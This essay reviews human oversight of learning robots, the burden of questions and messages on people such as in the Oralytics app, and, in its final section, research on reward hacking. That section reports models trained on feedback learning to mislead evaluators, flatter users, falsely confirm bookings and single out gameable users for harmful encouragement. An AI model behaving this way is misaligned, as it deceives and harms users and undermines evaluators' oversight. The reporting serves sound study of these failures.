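Choosing the right moment to ask still matters when people have other work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervised a robot while sorting objects. They reported a lower workload when a learned policy decided when to alert them than when alerts came at a fixed threshold or not at all. Participants had trouble dividing their attention, and mostly judged for themselves whether the robot needed help, based on whether it had stopped, slowed down or gone back to places it had already explored. These are signs that a robot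 is stuck, so people who rely on them could miss one that is moving quickly in a dangerous direction.

### Corrections in live reinforcement learning

A robot that only imitates its supervisor has difficulty outperforming them. HIL-SERL, the system presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the supervisor's takeovers for reinforcement learning instead. Researchers typically start it with 10 to 20 demonstrations. The robot then practises on its own, and a supervisor with a 3D joystick takes over whenever it gets stuck or seems likely to fail.

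The system saves every step in a store of past experience. It also saves the supervisor's corrections in a second store, with the demonstrations. The learning algorithm draws examples from both, so it trains on a correction more often than on an ordinary step. Because the reward still determines what counts as success, the robot can eventually stop following a correction if it finds a better action.

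Robots now learn some skills quickly enough for a person to watch every step. In tests reported in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), training took 18,000 to 82,000 steps, or 29 to 131 minutes, compared with the 100 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge. But with HIL-SERL, people controlled the robot for 54% of the steps on average, and for 77% when it was learning to fold a towel.

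In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model takes over much of this work. It estimates from camera images how close the robot is to completing its task and adds up how far recent progress falls short of an expected rate. If the shortfall persists, the model looks up a similar situation from earlier takeovers, picks a better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

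On five tasks, this lowered the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, a reduction of 57%. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, which the paper reports as an 8.6% improvement (seven percentage points divided by the original 81). With 20 test episodes per task, that is seven more successes in 100 attempts, which is too few to be sure that the robots became better, though the saving in labour is much clearer.

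Deng and colleagues conclude that people spend most of their effort rescuing robots from slow, unproductive exploration, and much less on catastrophic failures. This explains why the automation works, but it also limits how much the automation can improve safety. A robot that makes steady progress towards its goal builds up no shortfall, even if someone's hand is in the way, unless the model has learned that hands lead to failure. Deng and colleagues say that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures.

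The successor, UniIntervene++, learns during training which of three controllers to use. The first is the robot's own policy, the second steers the robot back towards a recorded demonstration, and the third runs a programmed sequence, such as opening the gripper and trying again. The system regularly makes the robot work without assistance to find out how much help it still needs. Lin and colleagues compared UniIntervene++ with earlier methods on five tasks. The last column converts the share of steps into steering time per hour of training.

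| Method | Average success | Steps under human control | Human steering per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% | 32 minutes |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% | 11 minutes |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% | 9 minutes |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% | 28 seconds |

The robot was not much more independent during training. Under UniIntervene++, it received help in 56% of the steps, almost all of it from the automatic controllers. People took over mainly early in training, when the robot could enter unsafe states.

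AutoSERL goes furthest towards removing the supervisor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that supervisors get tired, react inconsistently and cost a lot per hour of training. AutoSERL replaces them with rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path, it usually returns to within half a centimetre. If the robot gets stuck near the object, it backs up and replays part of the recording. In tasks with a fixed starting position, the rules switch off once the robot completes an episode with fewer than 10 corrections.

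AutoSERL reached a perfect score at least as fast as HIL-SERL in five of six tasks, which included inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. The spoon task took AutoSERL 35 minutes and HIL-SERL 70. A person still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, because the researchers assigned the rewards by hand.

The rules also don't work for failures that the recording doesn't cover. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an AutoSERL robot closed its gripper without catching a ring, then returned to the recorded path and continued without it. Because of such failures, people still controlled 14% of the steps in the comparison.

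### How good the corrections are

These systems are designed on the assumption that a supervisor's corrections are worth learning from. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight people experienced in steering robots. Each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned, for a total of 24 training runs. The researchers also trained a near-optimal policy for each task, which let them estimate the value of any action.

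People mostly stepped in when progress had stalled, and single bad actions explained little of the timing. Their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. On average, the actions people took during takeovers implied a route to the goal about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for their demonstrations.

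These figures measure progress on the task, so a good safety intervention can score badly. Someone who pulls a robot arm away from a child's face also moves it further from the cup it was reaching for. The study is evidence that people are mediocre teachers when they step in mid-task, but it didn't measure how well they prevent injuries, because nobody could get hurt in the simulation.

The conflict between protecting and teaching also appears on real robots. In one *OHP-RL* experiment, supervisors moved a robot arm to a safe area instead of back towards the task. The success rate of a method that partly imitates corrections then fell from 66% to 30%. The rate fell less, from 68% to 52%, for the paper's own method, which treats a correction only as a sign that the person preferred one action to another. A supervisor who always puts safety first may therefore get a worse robot, or have to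 supervise it for longer.

Taking over can itself make a robot move suddenly. *ROVE* (2026), which studies takeovers of humanoid robots, cites research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's arm and hand jump. The more joints a robot has, the harder it is for a person to match its posture before taking control.

Q-OIL treats corrections as hints about where to explore and gives the robot a small bonus for steps taken under human control. Reinforcement learning normally passes credit back to earlier actions, so this bonus could teach the robot to value the mistakes that made the person step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by using two separate estimates of future reward and keeping the bonus out of the one that passes credit backwards. In tests with people and real robots, their method had a success rate 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost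 30% less human effort.

### What removing the supervisor saves

A supervisor frees the robot when it gets stuck and prevents it from causing harm. The 2026 methods mainly automate the task of freeing the robot. That can make people safer when the robot works behind a fence, because a supervisor within its reach is often the person it is most likely to injure. With nobody nearby, the worst outcome is a broken robot or a damaged workpiece.

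In a kitchen or on a pavement, the supervisor may be the only protection for other people nearby. AutoSERL's recorded path avoids obstacles because the person who recorded it kept clear of them, but the recording doesn't account for a toddler who walks in later. The human override in UniIntervene++ deals with such cases only if someone is watching.

The share of steps under human control is therefore a poor measure of labour. It leaves out watching, judging success and putting objects back at the start of each episode, which the supervisor does by hand in Q-OIL's real-robot experiments. If someone has to supervise the robot for an hour, reducing the steering from 32 minutes to 28 seconds saves effort but no working time. It may also make the person less vigilant, since people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. One person could save time by supervising several robots,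 but a robot would then sometimes fail while the person was looking at another.

### Who takes the blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

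The car was under test and was not exploring, but Vasquez had essentially the same job as someone who guards a learning robot.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber paid members of Herzberg's family an undisclosed sum in a settlement.

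The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls positions like Vasquez's "moral crumple zones." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

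Her argument starts from the fact that many people share control of such a system, including designers and managers whom the public never sees. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to monitor it, then hands back control after something has gone wrong. But our ideas of responsibility developed around individuals who control their tools, so we tend to blame the person closest to the accident, even if they had little power to prevent it.

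Much of this fits the Tempe crash. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and disabled the cars' built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Uber's software also delayed braking for a second after detecting an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Vasquez had no say in these decisions.

The opposing view is that Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and she could have done it. Tempe police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention, and the safety board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber's rules prohibited using a phone while driving. Excusing supervisors who look away would also give them less reason to keep watching, and people like Herzberg depend on them.

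This is a good argument for holding Vasquez responsible, but a weak one for blaming her alone. The safety board also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a failure to deal with the complacency that automation causes. A company can foresee that a person who watches a mostly reliable machine alone for hours will sometimes stop paying attention, and it can do more about this than that person can. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and switched the built-in emergency braking back on.

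## Questions, messages and interruptions

A robot that works unsupervised may still ask its trainer questions, and an app may message its users partly to learn which messages work. Each interruption is small, but the person has other things to do, and the usual methods for choosing a question don't account for these other demands on the person's time.

Those methods pick the question whose answer would give the agent the most information. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), people taught a robot named Simon rules about pairs of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square. Each pair has six features: the colour, shape and size of both pieces. After one correct example, any of the six might or might not matter, so 2⁶ = 64 rules are still possible. If Simon asks about a pair that differs from the example in one feature,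 the pair is still a house under half of those rules, so either answer eliminates half of them. Six such questions, one for each feature, are enough to identify the rule.

Such questions are efficient for the agent but can be tiresome for the person. The agent asks about cases where its predictions are evenly split, and in messier tasks those are often borderline for people too. A household robot that can already tell clean plates from dirty ones will ask about the plate that held dry toast. Its next question may be unrelated, so the person has to start thinking afresh, or it may be nearly identical to the last. Such repetition also irritated people who supervised robots. The agent also asks when it can use the answer, whether or not the person is free.

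Questions that tire trainers can make their answers less accurate, so the agent learns less from each one. A question that splits the possibilities evenly yields one bit of information if answers are always right, 0.71 bits if they are right 95% of the time, and only 0.19 bits if they are right 75% of the time. A trainer whose accuracy drops from 95% to 75% therefore has to answer nearly four times as many questions to teach the same thing.

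Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, tested this concern with 26 people who taught a small humanoid robot, NAO. One strategy always asked about whatever the robot was least certain of. Another kept the teacher's workload low by considering how each question followed from the last, and a third combined the two. The combined strategy was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teachers felt they were doing. Racca's thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), concludes more broadly that efficient questions may not be the best when teachers make mistakes and are not always available.

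### Who decides when to ask

Questions can also make teaching easier. Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos reached that conclusion in *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience*, a case study on teaching language to a machine. Cakmak and colleagues found much the same, with reservations. Each of their 24 participants taught Simon in four ways: with Simon asking no questions, asking after every example, asking only under certain conditions, or asking only when the teacher invited questions.

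Without questions, only six of the 24 participants taught the rule exactly. Participants did better with each of the three kinds of questioning, and enjoyed them more. They found constant questions the easiest, and one said this was "because I didn't have to think", though others felt bombarded or sidelined. When they had to choose, two thirds preferred inviting questions to letting Simon decide when to ask them.

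The questions did not save significant time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule. Simon could ask for only one piece to be swapped at a time, so some questions were just steps towards a useful one. Participants often noticed when a question was pointless, and Cakmak and colleagues suspect that this made them less willing to answer good questions.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The session without questions always came first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Each way of teaching also came with its own rule, and many participants judged difficulty by how intuitive the rule was.

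Unlike Simon's teachers, the 12 participants in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) had other work to do. While a robot sorted cups by colour, they copied lists of words by hand at another table and walked over to score the robot's actions as good or bad. In the researchers' method, Active AMPS, the robot calls for attention only when no action in the current situation has received more approval than disapproval and enough time has passed since its last call. The researchers compared this with calls at fixed intervals and with an older method, AMPS, in which people chose when to watch. The robot took 12 actions in each round.

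| Method | Who decides when the person watches | Actions scored | Words copied | Annoyance (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPS | Person | 5.8 | 76.8 | 1.83 |
| Fixed intervals | Robot, on a schedule | 4.0 | 120.2 | 1.50 |
| Active AMPS | Robot, when uncertain | 3.0 | 136.3 | 1.33 |

With Active AMPS, people completed 77.5% more of their own work than with AMPS, and the robot received 48.5% less feedback. But the fixed schedule alone accounted for 43 of the 59 extra words, and Active AMPS raised output by only 13.4% over that schedule. Most of the gain therefore came from people no longer having to decide when to check on the robot, and less came from choosing the moments well. The differences in annoyance were small enough to be due to chance.

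The last two rows also give a rough estimate of the work lost to each request. One fewer visit went with 16 more copied words, about an eighth of a round's output.

It is less clear how asking less affected the robot's learning. When Kessler Faulkner and colleagues continued its training in simulation, all three methods did equally well, but 12 actions are too few to show much. In a longer simulation with an automated teacher, the robot learned faster with Active AMPS than with fixed intervals, and needed the teacher's attention for about 19 actions instead of 185.

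Both AMPS methods also explore mostly when someone is watching. About half the time during those periods, the robot picks from actions the teacher has never seen, and otherwise it prefers actions the teacher has approved. Exploring mostly under observation protects people when nobody is paying attention. It also means the teacher comes over to the robot when its movements are least predictable, which matters little with cups but would matter with a heavier load.

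In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the robot's questions were about the task the person was doing. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses tidied five objects per round in a mock home and taught a household robot who owned each object and where it belonged. In one round they volunteered the information, in another the robot asked after they had tidied, and in the third it asked while they tidied. Burden scores run from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

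| | Person volunteers | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload was practically the same in all three conditions. When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what it didn't know, and if it asked during the task, they also didn't have to remember what they had done. The evidence that questions during the task interrupt people more is weak. The difference across all three conditions was not significant, although the difference between asking during and after the task just reached the usual threshold for significance.

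One participant said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot" than worry later about having left something out. Another had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first, and a third wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Hu and colleagues tested each person in one session of about an hour, with the researchers' own objects. The robot could ask up to 15 questions in a round, and people might rank it differently if it did that every evening.

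### The price of an answer

Designers can model this burden mathematically as a penalty. Ordinarily, a reinforcement learning agent sees the reward for every action. In active reinforcement learning, it still earns each reward but sees it only if it incurs a fixed penalty c, which represents the effort of the person who supplies the score.

Suppose a robot lays the table in a way that is worth 0.6 to its owner. Another way has a 30% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 70% chance of being worth 0.3, so its expected value is 0.48. Trying it once costs 0.12 on average, plus c if the robot asks for a score. With probability 0.3, the answer reveals an improvement of 0.3 for each of the n remaining meals. Asking is worth it if

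0.3 × 0.3 × n > 0.12 + c

If there is no penalty for getting an answer, the trial is worthwhile when at least two meals remain. With a penalty of 1, at least 13 meals must remain, and with a penalty of 5, at least 57. Trying the new way without asking is a pure loss because the robot learns nothing from it.

Real answers are noisy, so one is rarely enough. If people answer only good or bad, and the agent already knows how often they like the old option, it needs roughly 1/Δ² answers to detect a difference of Δ in the approval rate. If each answer costs c, the total cost is about c/Δ². The better option gains Δ each time the agent uses it, so the agent recovers that cost only after about c/Δ³ uses. With c = 1, a difference of 0.2 takes 25 answers and 125 uses to recover their cost, while a difference of 0.1 takes 100 answers and 1,000 uses.

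An agent that weighs the burden its questions place on trainers will leave small improvements undiscovered. If it isn't penalized for asking, it has no reason to stop, and if asking also helps it avoid another penalty, it may learn to ask needlessly, as one coding assistant did.

A fixed penalty per question can't represent fatigue, because it penalizes the hundredth question no more than the first. The penalty has to depend on what the person has already put up with.

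### Oralytics and its price for messages

Oralytics is an app that learns when to send people messages that encourage them to brush their teeth. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) lists the planned types of message, which include feedback on earlier brushing, educational information, and the chance to win a gift for oneself or a charity. An electric toothbrush records the brushing. The algorithm decides twice a day for 70 days whether to send a message, or 140 times per person.

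Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set the reward for each decision as brushing quality minus a cost:

R = Q − C

Q = min(brushing time − time spent pressing too hard, 180)

Both times are in seconds. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. If the app sends no message, C is zero. If it sends one,

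C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > b] · 1[Ā > a₁] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > a₂]

Each bracketed term equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The first part penalizes sending many messages to someone who already brushes well, and the second penalizes sending very many to anyone.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| B̄ | Average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions | 0 to 180 | Toothbrush data |
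| Ā | Share of the last 14 decisions that led to a message | 0 to 1 | App records |
| b | Quality above which someone counts as a good brusher | 111 | Median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with longer times cut to 120 |
| a₁ | Share of messages that is too high for a good brusher | 0.5 | Experts' judgment |
| a₂ | Share of messages that is too high for anyone | 0.8 | Experts' judgment |
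| ξ₁, ξ₂ | Size of the penalties, in seconds of brushing | 100 each, as planned in 2022 | Simulation |

Both averages give recent decisions more weight. The latest decision counts for 11%, and each earlier one counts for a fourteenth less than the one after it, down to about 4% for the oldest.

For example, a good brusher with B̄ = 120 might have received messages at the last seven decisions and none at the seven before. Because of the weights, Ā is 0.63 instead of 0.5. This is above a₁ but below a₂, so the algorithm subtracts 100 from the reward if it sends another message. If the person then brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them, Q is 120 and R is 20. If they would have scored 105 without the message, R would have been 105. The message therefore lowers R by 85, even though it improved their brushing by 15 seconds.

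In this situation, no message could be worth sending, because the cap limits the improvement to 75 seconds. If Ā were above 0.8, both penalties would apply. They would total 200, more than the highest possible quality, so they would work almost like a constraint. In practice the effect is less abrupt, because the algorithm predicts rewards with a linear formula that smooths out sudden jumps.

With the second penalty, messaging people who brush badly can still be worthwhile. If someone would otherwise skip brushing, a message with a penalty of 100 is worth sending when it has more than an 83% chance of producing a 120-second session.

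### How the designers set the price

The penalty represents the delayed harm of sending too many messages, which can annoy people or make them stop noticing, so that later messages work less well. A more complex algorithm could learn these effects from data, but Trella and colleagues expected too little data per person for that, so they put their own estimate of the effects into the reward.

They used simulations to choose the size of the penalties. They modelled the simulated users on 13 people from another study who had received no messages, so they had to assume how well messages work and how fast people tire of them. Once a simulated user had received too many messages, later ones lost 20%, 50% or all of their effect, depending on the version of the simulation. After a week, the effect recovered if the messages had become less frequent and shrank further if they had not.

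In every version, having no penalty gave the worst results, both for the average user and for the quarter of users who brushed worst. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated users tired under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalty, with the same values of b, a₁ and a₂. The test shows that the penalty helps if real people tire the way the designers imagined, but not whether they do.

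The researchers also compared penalties in the simulation by total brushing quality, so messages that infuriate a user add nothing to the measured harm if the user brushes just as well.

### What the trial found

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, after a 10-person pilot described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The university's ethics board approved the main trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled and that an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven, leaving 72.

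The algorithm explored by sending messages at random, with a probability that rose with its confidence that a message would help. It used one model for everyone and updated it each Sunday. About five people joined every two weeks, so exploration with the early participants informed the messages sent to later ones.

Trella and colleagues examined what the agent had learned about 16 situations. In the evening, messages seemed to help people who had been brushing badly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. In the morning, messages did not seem worth sending to people who had been brushing almost ideally, had received a moderate number of messages and had opened the app the day before. The researchers reran the trial 500 times in simulations where messages made no difference in the situation being tested, and neither pattern looked like chance.

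A third pattern in the algorithm's estimates appeared to show that messages helped bad brushers in the morning if they had received a moderate number of messages and had not opened the app. The simulated trials without any real effect produced much the same trend. A team that trusted the estimates would have kept interrupting those people for no good reason.

Even the two better-supported findings are based on rewards that already include the penalty. The algorithm's estimate that a message isn't worth sending to a good brusher may therefore partly reflect what its designers assumed. The paper also leaves the trial's planned health analysis for later, so its results cover what the algorithm learned but not whether people's brushing improved.

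Many of the messages came too late to help. Participants had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the app relied on those times throughout. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) analysed 69 participants and counted 3,319 half-days with a message. People brushed in 1,808 of those half-days, and 47.6% of the time they brushed before the message arrived. About 860 messages therefore interrupted people after the brushing they were meant to improve. When people brushed after the message, they did so 2.2 hours later on average.

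The penalty does not reflect this, because it depends on how many messages people receive, not when they receive them. Gullapalli and colleagues therefore developed a method that keeps updating its estimate of when each person brushes. On the trial's data, this method placed messages shortly before brushing more often than the fixed times did.

The second phase, a randomised trial planned for spring 2025, now appears to be under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a start date of January 2026, an enrolment of 230 people and an expected end in September 2027. According to Veeva's *Personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, it lasts 19 weeks per person and has a control group that receives ordinary instruction and feedback without the personalised coaching. Gullapalli and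 colleagues are using their timing method in the current Oralytics trial, and the preliminary results, which concern only the timing of messages, agree with their earlier tests. The full trial is meant to test whether the coaching improves brushing.

### People who stop responding

The Oralytics penalty is based on the number of messages because the app can't measure annoyance. Someone who welcomes a daily reminder and someone who resents it get the same Ā and the same penalty for the next message. The app records whether people opened it the day before, but a person may not open it because they are irritated, busy or already brushing well.

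People who stop opening the app also keep receiving messages from an old schedule. Each morning, the system schedules messages for the rest of the 70 days to guard against technical failures, but the phone collects the latest schedule only when the person opens the app. The people most likely to be tired of the messages therefore don't benefit from anything the algorithm has since learned about when not to send messages until they open the app again.

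Trella and colleagues mention the high drop-out rates of health apps as a reason to limit burden, yet all their simulated users stay to the end. Drop-out can change which policy looks better. Suppose a gentle policy leads to 75 seconds of good brushing per session and nobody quits, while a pushy policy leads to 80 seconds but 20 of 100 users leave halfway through. The pushy policy looks better if the average covers only recorded sessions. If the missing sessions count as zero, its average drops to 72 and the gentle policy looks better. The true average for the pushy policy is probably between 72 and 80, since people who abandon an app don't necessarily stop brushing.

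Drop-out also changes what an algorithm learns. If the most easily annoyed people leave first, the remaining data come from people who tolerate messages well, and an algorithm that uses one model for everyone will treat newcomers as if they were equally patient. In the Oralytics data, 44% of half-days had no recorded brushing, and each gap could mean that the person forgot, used another toothbrush or had given up on the study.

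Gullapalli and colleagues left out ten participants because faulty synchronisation had sent them messages outside their 70 days in the study. This is sensible when studying timing, but it removes from the data some of the people the system interrupted when it should not have.

Designers could include the risk of drop-out in the penalty for each message. Suppose the app improves each session by 10 seconds for as long as someone keeps using it, and 100 decisions remain. If that user quits, 1,000 seconds of improvement are lost. If drop-out were the only harm and one more message raised the chance of quitting by 10 percentage points, the right penalty would be 100. If the message raised the chance by only half a point, the right penalty would be 5, or 0.5 with only ten decisions left. To choose among these figures, the designers would need to know how much one message changes the chance of quitting,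 which takes a large trial that tracks the people who leave.

In Oralytics, researchers decide how heavily to penalize the agent for taking up people's attention, and the same values apply to everyone. They seem to have set the penalty high, which protects people from too many messages but may also deny them some useful ones. A company that earns money from attention would have reason to set it low. Letting each person choose the penalty would be fairer in one respect, and most of Simon's teachers preferred to decide for themselves when to take questions. But when an agent pools what it learns across people, a person who sets a high penalty leaves more of the questions and trial messages to everyone else.

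## How an agent can learn to manipulate the people who score it

Asking people fewer questions saves them time but doesn't make their answers more reliable, and an agent can influence those answers. Its reward depends on how a person reacts, so if it explores and finds an action that gets a better reaction without helping the person, training makes that action more common.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The chatbot explores by picking its words partly at random, and 1 time in 100 it says the flight is booked. Users give a thumbs-up to 20% of the honest error messages and 80% of the false confirmations. In 10,000 such conversations, honest messages get 1,980 thumbs-up and false confirmations get 80. If the company trains the next version to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up, false confirmations rise from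 1% of replies to 80 in 2,060, or about 4%. Each further round multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by four, so the share climbs to 14%, 39% and then 72%.

None of this requires the chatbot to intend anything. The users were sincere, but they scored the message rather than the booking. Exploration only has to produce the first few false confirmations. After that, the chatbot would keep producing them even with its learning switched off, so most of the harm comes from the trained policy rather than from exploration.

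Manipulation through feedback takes three forms, and a remedy for one may not work for another:

- Fooling a person's judgement. The person wants a correct answer and gives a high score to a wrong one that looks correct.
- Pleasing the person. The person enjoys praise, agreement or encouragement that does them no good.
- Changing what the person wants. The person's tastes or opinions shift until they are easier to satisfy.

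### Fooling a person's judgement

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a standard training method makes people worse at spotting errors. Developers using this method train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. One language model learned to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another learned to write programs.

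The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computing students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Evaluators did not know whether an output was produced before or after training. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task | Reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
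|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the first of these rewards, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes per answer both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so the errors weren't due to laziness. They were also paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the increase in errors would lower their average pay from about $2.36 to $2.12 per answer.

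Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that was obviously irrelevant. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but people could easily find its error.

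Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they based the reward for programs on the two simplest tests in place of people's direct judgement. The test results agreed with evaluators almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem lay in the reward and not in the training algorithm.

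Advice is even easier to misjudge, because people score it before they know how things will turn out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Half of them used a chatbot trained on how satisfied customers were at the end of the conversation. They gave it 3.74 out of 5 on average, but only 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and 64% regretted buying. A larger language model simulated the customers whose feedback was used in training, so the study shows that the resulting chatbot can mislead real people, but not that their own feedback would have produced it.

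### Pleasing the person

Most people know this form from GPT-4o, a version of which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered its users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a controlled experiment on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji (Meta's "Love reaction") and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

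| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every reply, for instance to a user who kept typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

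Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. To get these, the company changed the chatbot's tone for everyone. Some of the increase may come from a warmer chatbot being nicer to use rather than from manipulation, and the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on paid raters' judgements, not from the users. But Han and colleagues also found that their reward model barely distinguished true replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Training a chatbot on hearts alone would therefore do little to make it accurate or careful.

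The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender trained on live feedback, argues by contrast that signals from real users reduce the risk of an agent exploiting errors in a reward model, because they directly reflect what people prefer. In its live tests, training on these signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. Real signals remove one source of error, but the agent can still exploit weaknesses in the users themselves. Watch time rises both when people enjoy the videos and when they can't stop watching, so the increase doesn't show which happened.

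### Singling out people whose feedback can be gamed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that when only a few users rewarded harmful behaviour, everyone else's feedback did not outweigh theirs. They repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models, in four settings.

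| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or use violence | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error | To report a false success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A pleasant first experience with something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
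| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in a different family of models, including one more than three times as large.

In these first experiments, every user gave feedback that the model could game. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing in users who reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else good advice.

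The majority's scores don't protect the gameable minority. Suppose, for example, that most users score good advice at 0.8 and harmful encouragement at 0.2, while the gameable 2% score them at 0.3 and 0.9.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.214 |
| Encouragement only for the gameable 2% | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the reward, so training eliminates that behavior. But once the model can tell the two groups apart, the majority's feedback no longer penalizes how it treats the minority. The average reward rises by only 0.012, which a company would barely notice, while the reward from gameable users triples.

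Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for flattery and toxicity. A test will not trigger the behaviour unless it includes the cues the model uses to identify gameable users.

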